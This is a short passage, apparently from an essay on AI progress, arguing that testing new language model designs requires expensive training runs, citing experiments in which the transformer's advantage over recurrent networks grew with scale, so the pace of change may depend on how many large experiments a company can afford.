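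Mathematics may also be a misleading guide to AI research, because a proof checker can test an idea with little computation. Testing a new language model design requires training the model, and the results of a small test can be deceptive. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grew with scale. Researchers who could afford only a small comparison would have known that the transformer was better, but not that it would take over the field. The pace of change may therefore depend on how many large experiments a company can pay for, however many ideas its AI systems propose.
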